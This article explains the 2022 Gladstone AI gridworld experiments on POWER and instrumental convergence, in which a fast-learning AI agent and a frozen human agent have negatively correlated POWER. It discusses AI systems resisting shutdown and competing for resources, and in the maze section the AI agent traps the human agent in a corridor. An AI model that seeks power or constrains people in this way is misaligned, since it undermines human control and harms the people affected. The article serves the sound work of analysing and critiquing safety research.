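# Human and AI POWER in multi-agent gridworlds: the 2022 Gladstone AI experiments

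## POWER: how useful a state is before the goal is known

The Gladstone AI experiments are computer simulations in which two agents move around a small grid. One agent stands for a human and the other for an AI that learns faster. When the two had unrelated goals, positions that were good for the AI tended to be bad for the human. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the safety startup Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo published the work between 12 and 14 October 2022 as three posts titled *Experiments in instrumental convergence* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The code followed on 24 October under the name POWERplay, according to the listing on LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* page.

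Neither agent has a single fixed goal in these simulations, so "good for the AI" needs a definition. Harris and Suo took theirs from earlier work by Alex Turner, who had proposed a measure called POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from power in the everyday sense.

### Instrumental convergence

An agent's terminal goal is what it wants for its own sake. Something has instrumental value for the agent if it is a means to that goal. Money is the usual example, since it helps both a person who wants to sail around the world and one who wants to found a school. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same few means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of terminal goals. Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument about AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012.

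If the thesis holds for AI systems, a machine could compete with people for resources or resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker answered that people who worry about this are projecting human motives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to put the dispute in mathematical terms by defining "power" and proving claims about it. Philosophers still debate how much the thesis predicts, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) addresses that question.

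### A grid as a decision process

Turner uses the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

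In a gridworld, each cell is a state, and the agent can stay where it is or step up, down, left or right where no wall is in the way. Textbook gridworlds usually have a fixed goal. For example, the maze in *Gridworlds in Package pomdp*, a guide to statistical software, has one goal cell with a reward of 1. Gladstone's grids have no goal cell. Every cell has some reward, and the rewards change from one trial to the next.

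The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward more the later it arrives. An agent that starts in state s and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on collects a discounted total of R(s) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. At γ = 0.01, a reward two steps away counts a hundredth as much as a reward one step away, so the agent is short-sighted. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight.

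A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The optimal policy collects the largest discounted total, and the optimal value V*(s,γ) is that total when the agent starts from s.

### The definition

An optimal value belongs to one reward function, so it tells us how good a state is for one goal. Turner and colleagues average over many goals:

POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s,γ) − R(s)]

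The E is an average over reward functions drawn from some distribution, with the agent acting optimally for each one. The measure therefore suits an agent that must choose a state before learning its goal.

The formula subtracts the current reward R(s) because POWER is supposed to measure control over the future, and the agent receives R(s) just for starting in that state.

The factor (1−γ)/γ rescales the agent's total future reward, which otherwise grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by 1−γ turns the total into an average per step, and dividing by γ removes the discount on the first future step. For example, if the agent received the same reward r at every future step, V* − R(s) would be γr/(1−γ), and its POWER would be r.

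POWER measures instrumental value because it averages over goals, but the result depends on the distribution those goals are drawn from. If every reward function in the distribution gave a reward only at one particular dead end, that dead end would have the most POWER on the grid. For all the single-agent results, Harris drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Rewards depend only on where the agent is, not on the action that took it there.

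Harris used value iteration to find the optimal policy for each sampled reward function. The method starts with a guess at every cell's value, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the cell's own reward plus γ times the best value among the cells reachable next, until the values converge. Two routes almost never tie exactly under this distribution, so a sampled reward function almost always fully determines the agent's behaviour.

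### The short-sighted limit

For a very short-sighted agent, the formula is simple enough to work out by hand. As γ approaches 0, only the next step counts, so the agent moves to the cell with the highest reward within reach. If it can be in any of k cells next, its POWER is the expected highest of k random numbers between 0 and 1, which is k/(k+1).

Staying put counts as an option. At a dead end the agent can stay or go back, so k = 2 and POWER is 2/3. In a corridor it can stay or go either way, so POWER is 3/4. At a three-way junction POWER is 4/5. Each extra option adds less POWER than the one before. A third option adds about 0.083, and a fourth adds 0.05.

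Options raise a state's POWER because the agent picks among them after its goal is fixed. A state with only one possible future has a POWER of 1/2 under this distribution, the average of one random draw, whatever the discount factor.

### One agent in a maze

Harris began with an open 3x3 grid. An agent in a corner may need four steps to reach its best cell, while an agent in the centre needs at most two. As expected, the computed POWER was higher at the centre than at the corners.

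The next grid was a 7x7 maze with 31 open cells, according to *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022), the third post of the series. At γ = 0.01 the agent's POWER followed the k/(k+1) pattern. It was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and cells of the same type had about the same POWER wherever they lay in the maze.

For the far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), high POWER instead gathers around a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions, each with three exits. From the first, the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom-right corner; from the second, it can reach any cell in the maze within seven. The short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both, but the far-sighted agent has more at the second. As γ increases from 0.01 to 0.99, the peaks at local junctions give way to the central cluster.

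A larger grid, with 220 cells in an irregular layout that Harris calls a "robot face", gave the same result. POWER depended mostly on local features for a short-sighted agent and on more distant ones for a far-sighted agent. Harris reports seeing this effect at every scale and across environments, though he calls that evidence anecdotal.

POWER is "concentrated" only relative to other cells at the same γ. Absolute POWER rises everywhere as γ rises, and the colours in the animated sweep run from the lowest to the highest value within each frame, so a small difference can look large. Turner and colleagues showed that, with rewards between 0 and 1, two states differ in POWER by at most 1−γ if the agent can step between them in either direction. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.01 per step, so no cell in the maze can fall more than 0.07 below the junction that has everything within seven steps. For the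 short-sighted agent, the gap between a dead end and a junction is about 0.13. The centre gives a far-sighted agent a shorter walk to the best of the 31 cells, but the length of that walk stops mattering as γ approaches 1, because the agent can remain there once it arrives. POWER therefore tends to 31/32 in every cell.

Harris writes that absolute POWER always increases with γ. This is true on these grids because the agent may always stay where it is, but it is not true of every decision process. One state in Turner's paper has a neighbour that the agent can visit but must leave at once, and that state's POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

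Harris took the concentration as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for the few positions they all value. He drew no firm conclusion because these grids held only one agent.

### Is power the same as open options?

A reader of the first post doubted that a measure which rewards open options captures power at all, and gave three cases.

One was a negotiation in which a buyer and a seller would both settle for any price between $5,000 and $10,000 for a used car. If the buyer publicly and verifiably binds himself to pay no more than $5,000, the seller's best move is to accept. Giving up options has improved the buyer's position. Harris replied that the balance between losing one's own options and constraining someone else's depends on the context, and he did not know which would matter more here. He pointed to a case from the later two-agent runs, in which the AI gained POWER from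 having the option to trap the human in a corridor, and concluded that being able to bind oneself has instrumental value even where doing so may not help. The objection does succeed against the single-agent measure, though. With no other party to influence, removing an action can never raise an agent's optimal value, so single-agent POWER cannot capture the buyer's gain.

The second case was about ageing. Every decision in a finite life rules out some options, so babies should have more power than adults. Harris accepted the reasoning and suggested an experiment with a "death" state that the agent enters after a set number of turns and can never leave.

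An appendix to Turner and colleagues gives a better answer. Ordinary POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. That includes the policy of picking the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say a person has the power to win the lottery. The appendix defines a variant that counts only the policies the agent knows how to find. In its example, an agent faces five possible final states, two of which are extremely hard to discover. With uniform rewards, the agent's POWER in the far-sighted limit is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. Under this definition, a baby has little POWER despite its many possible futures, because it doesn't know how to reach most of them.

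The last case was the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It raises doubts about averaging over goals, because its design might make it hopeless at every other goal, yet we would still call it powerful if it were far more capable than people. Harris answered by describing two phases. The machine first accumulates POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into computing hardware, which would be equally useful to a maximiser of thumbtacks or safety pins. It then uses that POWER to make paperclips, giving up its other options along the way until it has none left. He proposed testing this on a small scale by tracking an agent's POWER along its path to see whether it rises and then falls.

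This is a plausible account of how POWER might change over time, although Harris's end point of "zero POWER" is imprecise, since a state with no way out scores 1/2 under his own reward distribution. It answers the reader's complaint less well. The definition works out a new optimal policy for every goal, so POWER measures how much a position would offer an agent that could pursue any goal, not how good a machine built for one purpose is at that purpose.

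### From positions to behaviour

A high-POWER state is useful on average, but an agent will not necessarily go there. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second route is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions.

Their theorems show that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, to head for the larger sets of possible final states. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite decision processes, and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, has since stressed how much depends on the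 way an agent turns goals into plans. He argues that the environment determines which outcomes are available and how hard they are to reach, but not which one the agent pursues. In its single-agent grids, Gladstone settled this by assumption, using value iteration so that the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it draws.

The theorems also establish nothing definite about other agents in the environment. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but said they did not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER take it from other agents.

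## POWER for two agents: a human who learns first and an AI that learns second

Single-agent POWER is the average optimal value across the goals the agent might have. With a second agent on the grid, "optimal" no longer has a clear meaning, because each agent's best move depends on what the other does.

The game of Chicken shows the difficulty. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver does best by going straight if the other swerves, and by swerving if the other doesn't. Game theorists call a combination of strategies a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Chicken has one equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and another in which the second does, and the two are worth very different amounts to each driver. So the game has no single value to a driver when both play optimally.

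Harris and Suo rejected the obvious extension of POWER to two agents, which would use the agents' values at a Nash equilibrium. Some games have several equilibria, and for those the definition would not give a single number.

### An earlier definition for one-shot games

Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner had already found a way around the problem for games in which everyone moves once, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). They take the other players' strategies as given, good or bad, and measure the most reward a player could get in response.

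Their example is a team project. Each member has a goal for the finished work, such as speed or a favourite feature. A member has the most POWER the project allows when teammates carry out every request, and the least when they sabotage everything. Most teams fall in between because their members' goals partly overlap.

The formal version uses a Bayesian game. Each player i receives a type tᵢ, which fixes that player's goal, from a joint distribution that everyone knows. The players then act simultaneously, and player i's reward depends on tᵢ and on everybody's actions. Write σ for the full set of strategies and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i. Let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the reward player i can expect from action aᵢ, given the uncertainty about the others' types and moves. Then

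POWER(i, σ) = E[max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

where the average runs over player i's possible types.

Stavrianos and Turner proved that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total c, the players' POWERs add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A player's POWER is the reward from their best response, which is at least the reward from their actual strategy. Since the actual rewards sum to c, the POWERs must sum to at least c. The two sums are equal only if every player's strategy is already a best response, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

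In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. If both always show heads, the matcher already wins 1 and the other player could win 1 by switching to tails, so their POWERs sum to 2 although their rewards sum to 0. If both choose heads or tails with equal odds, neither can expect to gain by changing, and their POWERs sum to 0.

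Turner had expected the sum of the players' POWER to stay constant however they behaved. It doesn't, because the definition counts every player's chance to exploit the others' mistakes, even when the players could not all take those chances at once. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that total POWER then rises as everybody plays worse, and he suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner defended the result by saying that better play leaves less to exploit. That is true, but Kokotajlo's objection limits what we can conclude about conflict from the theorem. Total POWER can fall simply because the players have stopped making mistakes, which leaves them no worse off as a group.

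The post generalizes the theorem into an idea it calls power-scarcity: one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. The proof covers only fully opposed goals. Stavrianos and Turner suspected, but had not proved, that players who all share the same rewards could all have their best-case POWER at once. They left the cases in between open and suggested that a measure of correlation between reward functions might help resolve them. Unrelated goals are one of those cases, since rewards that vary independently do not always add up to the same total. Stavrianos wrote in a comment that a general result would give people a direct reason to expect competition for POWER from an AI whose goals were roughly unrelated to theirs.

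Harris calls this earlier setting limited. It was limited for his purposes because everyone moves only once, so there is no grid to move around and no set of states to compare.

### The procedure

Harris and Suo avoid having to choose between equilibria by making the agents learn in turn. They reason that nature seems fixed to a human learner because people learn much faster than evolution does, and that people would likewise seem fixed to a powerful AI, which would compute at electronic speeds and learn much faster than they do. Agent H, the human, therefore learns first, in a world without a working AI. Agent A, the AI, then learns in a world that contains a human whose habits no longer change.

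Harris and Suo follow the same steps in all their two-agent runs:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, R_H for the human and R_A for the AI, from a joint distribution. The choice of distribution sets how closely the two agents' goals agree.
2. Give Agent A a seed policy, which is a fixed way of behaving. Here A picks at random among its available moves, with equal odds. Find Agent H's best policy π_H for R_H against it.
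3. Freeze π_H. Find Agent A's best policy π_A for R_A against the frozen human.
4. Let the two policies run together, and work out how much discounted reward each agent collects from every starting state.
5. Repeat for many pairs of reward functions and average the results.

The seed policy represents an AI that nobody has built yet. Its components are just part of the natural environment, and the human can plan around them like any other part of it.

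Each state is now a joint state, consisting of both agents' positions, and each policy gives an action for every joint state. With a frozen policy, H therefore still moves and reacts to A's position, but it no longer learns and continues to act as if A's moves were random.

The technical appendix to the series' second post defines the two POWERs as follows:

POWER_H(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s,γ | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

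POWER_A(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V_A(s,γ | π_A, π_H) − R_A(s)]

V_H is the discounted reward that H collects from joint state s when H follows π_H and A follows π_A, and V_A is the same for A. Both averages are over the pairs of reward functions. The formula for H in the main text of the second post, and in the recap in the third, has R_A(s) where it should have R_H(s). This error would not have changed any numbers, because both rewards average 1/2 in every state.

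The formulas for POWER_H and POWER_A look alike but measure different things. A's policy is the best available given what H does, so POWER_A keeps its original meaning. H's policy was the best one against a random partner, but it usually isn't the best against the real A. Harris and Suo acknowledge that this loosens the original definition, which considered only optimal values. POWER_H measures how an unprepared human fares in a world that an AI dominates. A human who could learn again might do better from the same state, whereas Stavrianos and Turner's definition always assumes the best response.

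Committing first can be an advantage, as it was for the car buyer who bound himself to a price. Turner mentioned this kind of power in the 2021 discussion but set it aside as out of scope. His example was a driver in the game of Chicken who tears off the steering wheel. Agent H also commits first, but it doesn't know that anyone will respond, so it cannot choose a commitment that would steer the AI.

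### Rewards depend on both positions

The 3x3 grid has 9 x 9 = 81 joint states, and a reward function assigns a number to each, so agent H has 81 rewards rather than nine. Being in the top-left corner might give H a reward of 0.9 when A is in the centre and 0.2 when A is on an edge. Harris and Suo draw these rewards as in the single-agent runs, with a separate draw for each joint state. When the agents have unrelated goals, R_H and R_A are also independent of each other.

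In the 3x3 experiments, the agents affect each other only because their rewards depend on both agents' positions. They can pass through one another and share a cell, so A can't block H's path. But every step A takes changes which of the 81 rewards H receives. If H's reward depended only on its own cell, A's position would not affect H's POWER on this grid.

### One step ahead

For very short-sighted agents, we can again work out POWER by hand from the definitions. Let γ be close to 0, so that only the next reward counts, and let the two agents have unrelated goals. From the current joint state, H can be in any of k cells next and A in any of n, each including its current cell.

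H learns first. It expects A to land on each of the n cells with equal probability, so a move to any given cell is worth the average of n rewards, one for each place A might end up. H compares k of these averages and moves to the cell with the highest.

A learns next, and it knows which cell H will choose. A therefore picks the best of n possible joint states, each with its own reward. Its POWER is n/(n+1), the same as for a single agent with n options.

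H's actual reward depends on where A goes. A chooses by its own rewards, which are independent of H's, so to H all n cells remain equally likely. On average, H gets the reward it planned for. Its POWER is the expected maximum of k averages, each taken over n uniform draws.

On the 3x3 grid an agent has three options in a corner, four at an edge and five in the centre, which gives these values:

| Agent H | Agent A | H's POWER | A's POWER |
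|---|---|---|---|
| centre | corner | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| centre | centre | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| corner | corner | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| corner | centre | 0.61 | 0.83 |

H has less POWER when A has more options, because averages over more draws cluster more closely around 1/2. The standard deviation of an average is about 0.17 for three draws and 0.13 for five. H still picks the best of its k averages, but the best is not much better than the rest. If A could not move, each average would be a single draw, and H in the centre would have a POWER of 0.83.

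H's position makes no difference to A because A can predict H's step exactly. However many cells H could move to, it moves to only one, and A then has n rewards to choose from. Harris and Suo found that H's position made almost no difference to A in many of their simulations. They also attribute this to A's ability to exploit a fixed, predictable policy, although they note that the pattern is not universal.

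In this limit, A affects H no differently than a random walker would. H is at a disadvantage because it can't foresee A's step. If H knew that step in advance and A did not adjust, H could pick the best of k single rewards, and its POWER would be k/(k+1) for any n. The result also depends on the agents' goals being unrelated. If their rewards were identical, A's choice would also benefit H, and on this grid extra options for A would raise H's POWER.

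The one-step formula can be checked against results from the 7x7 maze. At γ = 0.1, with H in the same cell both times, Harris and Suo computed a POWER for H of 0.680 when A stood in a corridor (n = 3) and 0.653 when A stood at a junction (n = 4). For a human with four options, the formula gives 0.67 and 0.65. Exact agreement isn't expected, because γ = 0.1 still gives later steps a little weight.

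### The choice of seed policy

Harris and Suo warn that the seed policy can significantly affect both agents' POWERs and how the agents interact. They tested only one seed policy, random moves.

Suppose that, in the one-step case, the seed policy kept A standing still. H would then pick the best of its k rewards, assuming that A stays where it is. But the optimised A stays there only one time in n. Otherwise it moves to a cell that H ignored when choosing, and H's reward then averages 1/2. H's POWER would drop from 0.69 to 0.61 with H in the centre and A in a corner, and from 0.65 to 0.57 with both in the centre. A's POWER would not change.

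Training against random moves therefore favours H when the agents are very short-sighted and have unrelated goals, because it prepares H for the mix of moves it will later meet. Over longer horizons, random moves no longer resemble those of an optimised A, which heads for the joint states it values and tries to stay in them rather than drifting. Harris and Suo encouraged others to test different seed policies with their POWERplay code, which Gladstone AI describes as covering "certain tractable" settings with several agents.

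### Objections to the frozen human

Readers of the second post questioned the assumptions, and the authors conceded a good deal.

One commenter agreed that AI would probably learn far faster than people in the long term, partly because people can't easily modify their brains, but doubted that this would hold in the short term. The authors accepted the point, calling the setup a useful model of the limit case but "not really so in the transient case". This is a large concession because, while learning speeds are still comparable, people can notice what an AI is doing and change how they respond to it, which Agent H cannot do.

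The model is also slightly inconsistent. Harris and Suo assume that people will have some influence over the goals of the AI they build, which is one reason they draw the two reward functions as a pair. But Agent H, which represents those people, plans as though no AI would ever exist.

Another commenter asked about two agents who want exactly the same house built but can't see each other's thinking. Each might reason that the house is more likely to turn out right if it survives to finish the work, and so gather resources to protect itself. The two could then end up fighting over supplies despite their shared goal. The authors replied that their setup avoids this question because A has perfect information about the relevant parts of H's policy, and H never considers that A exists.

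They thought it would be interesting to relax these assumptions, but that alone would not make the problem show up when the two POWERs are compared. Agents with identical rewards receive the same amount at the same time, however badly they understand each other. A pointless fight would lower both POWERs equally, so the agents would still look perfectly aligned.

In a note added to Stavrianos's post on his own website, Turner calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as "specifying goals". In his view, rewards during training shape what a system becomes, and the system need not end up wanting reward. This objection doesn't apply to the two-agent simulations, because they use value iteration as the single-agent ones did, but it does apply to using Agent A to draw conclusions about an AI that acquires its behaviour through training.

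Chess was a harder case. A player with pieces in the centre of the board seems to have a kind of power, even though both players' only goal is to win. The commenter who raised this suggested that this power is the ability to respond to whatever the opponent does. The authors admitted that their definition is of little use here, since the only way to fit chess into it is to have a human play a superintelligent AI.

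They suspected that a variant would do better, with one side moving at random and the other having a range of possible goals concerning the pieces on the board. High-POWER positions would then probably be those with high mobility. This seems plausible, but a random opponent is effectively part of the environment, so the variant amounts to single-agent POWER and leaves out the opponent who plans. Stavrianos and Turner's definition allows for two equal players, and their example is a chess game between beginners. But the definition requires someone to specify how both sides play, and Adam Shimi pointed out in the comments that working this out is itself a complex problem.

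## What the experiments found

Each agent has a POWER in every joint state, so we can check whether the states that are good for the human are also good for the AI. Harris and Suo do this with two correlation coefficients, one for the agents' goals and one for their POWERs.

### Two correlations

The reward correlation β measures how far the agents' goals agree. In any one joint state, the rewards of H and A vary from trial to trial, and β is the ordinary correlation between them:

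β = Cov(R_H, R_A) / (σ_H σ_A)

Here σ_H and σ_A are the standard deviations of the two rewards. Harris and Suo draw rewards the same way for every joint state, so β is the same everywhere on the grid. β is 1 if the agents always have identical reward functions and 0 if their reward functions are unrelated.

Harris and Suo call β crude and say it would be no use as a measure of alignment in any real application, because two sets of rewards can agree almost everywhere and still conflict where it matters most. Suppose A's rewards in a hundred states are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and H has the same rewards except for getting 0 in the state A values most. The correlation across the hundred states is about 0.94, yet a far-sighted A would head for the one state where H gets nothing, a kind of conflict that is absent from the rewards in these experiments.

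Harris and Suo plot each joint state as a point, with H's POWER on the horizontal axis and A's on the vertical axis. The POWER correlation α is the correlation across all the points. One reader asked what the two correlations would mean for a person who builds a house with an AI's help. Harris and Suo replied that if the person and the AI both want a swimming pool, a big hole in the backyard gives both high POWER. States like that make α positive.

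α compares states with one another. It does not track power changing hands over time, so a negative α doesn't mean that A gains POWER and H loses it as a run goes on. It means that in the joint states where A's POWER is above its average, H's POWER tends to be below its own average. Each joint state counts once, however rarely the agents would visit it. The level of POWER makes no difference either: adding 0.1 to H's POWER in every state would leave α unchanged.

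### Identical goals on the 3x3 grid

Harris and Suo first tested agents with identical goals on the 3x3 grid. The agents move simultaneously and always collect the same reward, so their POWERs are equal in all 81 joint states and α = 1.

The human's POWER was higher when both agents were in the centre than when the human was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, because the AI had more options in the centre and used them to pursue the human's goal.

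H's POWER depended slightly more on A's position than on its own. It was 0.9206 with A in the centre and H in the top-left corner, and 0.9139 with H in the centre and A in a corner, a difference of 0.0067. Harris and Suo describe this as the human trusting the AI to look after the human's interests better than the human could. The training procedure suggests a simpler explanation. A can make better use of a central position because it chooses its moves knowing H's policy, whereas H planned for a partner that moves at random.

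### Unrelated goals on the 3x3 grid

When H and A had unrelated goals, α fell to about −0.5. Moving A from a corner to the centre now lowered H's POWER instead of raising it. H's POWER was highest when H was in the centre and A was in a corner. A's POWER rose as A moved from a corner to an edge to the centre, and hardly changed with H's position.

Harris and Suo gave the name "instrumental misalignment-by-default" to this pattern, in which the agents' goals are unrelated (β = 0) but their POWERs are negatively correlated (α < 0). They found it remarkable that the pattern appeared on such a small grid, where neither agent could block the other.

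The one-step formulas give a similar figure. Applied to all 81 joint states, they put α at about −0.6 for very short-sighted agents. They also show why α isn't closer to −1:

| A's position | H's POWER, averaged over H's positions | A's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| corner | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| edge | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| centre | 0.62 | 0.83 |

These three pairs of values lie almost exactly on a straight line with negative slope, so their correlation is close to −1. But H's POWER also depends on H's position, while A's POWER in this limit does not. This scatters the 81 points to the left and right of the line, which weakens the correlation.

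The −0.5 figure also depends on the seed policy of random moves. In early tests, Harris and Suo found that other seed policies changed the results fairly strongly, and that deterministic ones tended to leave H more exposed to exploitation by A. They did not publish the data from these tests.

### How much agreement brings the correlation to zero

Harris and Suo next asked how similar the agents' goals must be before α stops being negative. To get values of β between 0 and 1, they mixed the two cases they had already studied, giving the agents identical reward functions with probability β in each trial and unrelated ones otherwise. Only the trials with identical rewards contribute to the covariance, so the reward correlation across trials is exactly β. They note that this method works for any distribution of rewards and leaves each agent's own distribution unchanged.

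As β rose, α climbed from about −0.5 to 1, crossing zero when β was about 0.2. Harris and Suo conclude that the human needs to make a "non-trivial" effort at alignment just to bring α up to zero. They report that their unpublished experiments also suggested that two agents need somewhat positively correlated goals to avoid interfering with each other's freedom of action.

The figure of 0.2 depends on the mixing method, as the authors explain in a footnote that credits Turner with the observation. For either agent, a state's POWER at an intermediate β is a straight-line mix of its values at the two extremes:

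POWER_β = β · POWER₁ + (1 − β) · POWER₀

POWER₁ is the state's POWER when the agents have identical goals, and POWER₀ is its POWER when their goals are unrelated. The equation holds because POWER is an average over trials, and changing β changes only the proportion of trials with identical goals, not what the agents do in any given trial. For example, if a state's POWER is 0.9 with identical goals and 0.7 with unrelated goals, its POWER at β = 0.2 is 0.74. On the plot, each point moves in a straight line at constant speed as β increases.

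α doesn't change at a constant rate, because it depends on the covariance between two such mixtures. Write P for the POWER that both agents have when their goals are identical, and h and a for the POWERs of H and A when their goals are unrelated. The covariance across states is then

β² · Var(P) + β(1 − β) · [Cov(P, h) + Cov(P, a)] + (1 − β)² · Cov(h, a)

At β = 0, only the last term remains, and it is negative. α reaches zero at the value of β where the other terms cancel it. This threshold depends on how much the POWERs vary from state to state at each extreme, so it could be different on another grid even with the same mixing method.

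In these experiments, β is the share of trials in which A has exactly H's goal. In the other trials A's goal is unrelated to H's, so no trial contains an AI that partly shares the human's goal. The threshold of β = 0.2 therefore corresponds to a one-in-five chance of complete alignment.

In every trial, an experimenter could instead give A a reward made up of 17% of H's reward and 83% of an unrelated one. This would also produce a β of about 0.2, but A would choose different moves, and α could cross zero at a different value of β.

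### The maze

The third post returns to the 7x7 maze with 31 open cells, and the agents' goals are unrelated throughout. Harris and Suo varied how far ahead the agents look and whether they can get in each other's way. In half of the runs the agents could share a cell, as on the 3x3 grid. The other half added a no-overlap rule, which forbids the agents from occupying the same cell at the same time. An agent standing in a corridor then blocks it. These are the values of α:

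| Discount factor γ | Agents may share a cell | No-overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative. Gladstone AI ran hundreds of experiments and had room to describe only a few, so these four are a selection. Readers can easily check them with a tool in POWERplay that reproduces any figure from the three posts.

The rule also removes the 31 joint states in which the agents share a cell, reducing the total from 961 to 930. This alone would probably shift α by only a few hundredths, so most of the difference between the two columns must come from the blocking itself.

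When the agents could share a cell, the results for short-sighted agents resembled those from the 3x3 grid. H's POWER was highest when H was at a junction and A was at a dead end. A's POWER depended mostly on its own options and very little on where H was.

For the far-sighted agents, being near the middle of the maze mattered more than being at a local junction. H's POWER was higher when H was near the middle and lower when A was there. A's POWER again depended mainly on its own position.

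Lengthening the horizon from γ = 0.1 to γ = 0.99 weakened the negative correlation between H's POWER and A's POWER from −0.54 to −0.32. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in H's POWER that a linear relationship with A's POWER accounts for, which is about 29% at γ = 0.1 and about 10% at γ = 0.99.

After the single-agent maze experiment, Harris suspected that far-sighted agents might compete for the few central cells. In the two-agent maze, those cells again had the most POWER, but α moved towards zero.

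### Short-sighted agents that can block each other

At γ = 0.1, the no-overlap rule brought α closer to zero, from −0.54 to −0.45. The authors illustrate how with two joint states in which H stands in the same cell. A is next to H in a corridor in the first state and at a junction in the second.

| | H's POWER, cell sharing allowed | H's POWER, no-overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| A beside H in a corridor | 0.680 | 0.640 |
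| A at a junction | 0.653 | 0.651 |

Without the rule, H is better off in the first state because A has fewer options there. With the rule, A blocks one of H's exits in the first state, which lowers H's POWER there by 0.040. H's POWER in the second state barely changes, so H is now better off in the second state.

A's POWER is no longer almost independent of H's position, because H now blocks A too when the agents are adjacent. Both agents therefore have relatively low POWER in adjacent states, which raises the correlation between their POWER values.

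Harris and Suo say that the agents will on average "collaborate" to avoid these states, but the calculation shows only that both agents have less POWER when they are adjacent. In any given trial, each agent pursues its own rewards, which may lead it right next to the other.

### Far-sighted agents and the dead-end corridor

At γ = 0.99, the rule instead strengthened the negative correlation, from −0.32 to −0.45. Harris and Suo traced the change to a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze, where A can trap H by standing at the entrance.

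In one group of states, A is two steps away from being able to close the corridor. H's POWER is much lower in the two cells where A could trap it than elsewhere, and A's POWER is highest when H is in those cells. On the plot, these states form a small cluster at the top left, where A's POWER is at its maximum and H's is low.

A can keep H in the corridor indefinitely by standing at the entrance. A gains from this because its rewards depend on H's position as well as its own, and blocking H lets A maintain some combinations of positions that H's fixed policy would otherwise prevent. For some of A's reward functions, one of those combinations will be worth more than anything else A could reach, and for the rest, A can leave H alone.

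Blocking also requires A to stay at the entrance and give up its own freedom to move. Harris said in his reply about the car buyer that A's POWERs in this part of the maze show that A does better by preserving its own options than by constraining H's. Having the option to trap H raises A's POWER more than using that option does.

The cluster contains only a handful of the 930 joint states, so a few extreme points may account for much of the change in α. Recalculating the correlation without them would show how much. The change is also weak evidence that far-sighted agents conflict more. It brought their α to −0.45, the same as for short-sighted agents under the same rule and less negative than the −0.54 for short-sighted agents that could share a cell.

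A's POWER visibly benefited from being able to block the corridor only at long horizons. When Harris and Suo tried different discount factors, they were surprised to find that this benefit emerged "fairly abruptly" somewhere above γ = 0.9. They did not publish the data from these trials, and they suggested that others investigate how common such shifts are.

It makes sense that the option needs a high γ, because A must first spend a few steps reaching the entrance and the benefit arrives over many later steps. A reward twenty steps away keeps only 12% of its weight at γ = 0.9 but 82% at γ = 0.99. The abruptness is harder to judge. POWER is an average over many reward functions and should change smoothly with γ, so the effect may have grown gradually until it was large enough to stand out on a heat map.

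## What the negative correlation shows and what it does not

Harris and Suo conclude that two agents in this position "will, in expectation, compete with one another", because the agents' rewards are unrelated and H's POWER tends to be low in the joint states where A's is high. Both premises hold in the simulations, but the step from them to competition is harder to justify. We usually say that two parties compete when at least one of them gains by holding the other back, and POWERs can be negatively correlated even when neither agent gains this way.

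### A negative correlation without rivalry

The one-step formulas for very short-sighted agents give an α of about −0.60 on the 3x3 grid, near the measured −0.5. In this case, H does worse when A has more options only because H can't tell where A will land, even though A gains nothing when H does badly. A's unpredictability could therefore explain most of the measured correlation, although the calculation can't confirm this for agents that look further ahead.

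The negative correlation doesn't depend on the AI's advantage in learning either. If each agent plans as though the other moves at random, and neither foresees the other's next step, the same formulas give an α of about −0.96, because each agent's POWER rises with its own options and falls with the other's. In Gladstone's setup, the correlation is weaker because A knows H's next step.

α would also be exactly the same if the AI learned first and the human second, because the two agents have the same moves and the same distribution of rewards. A negative α is therefore no evidence that the AI dominates the human. For that, we would have to compare the levels of their POWERs.

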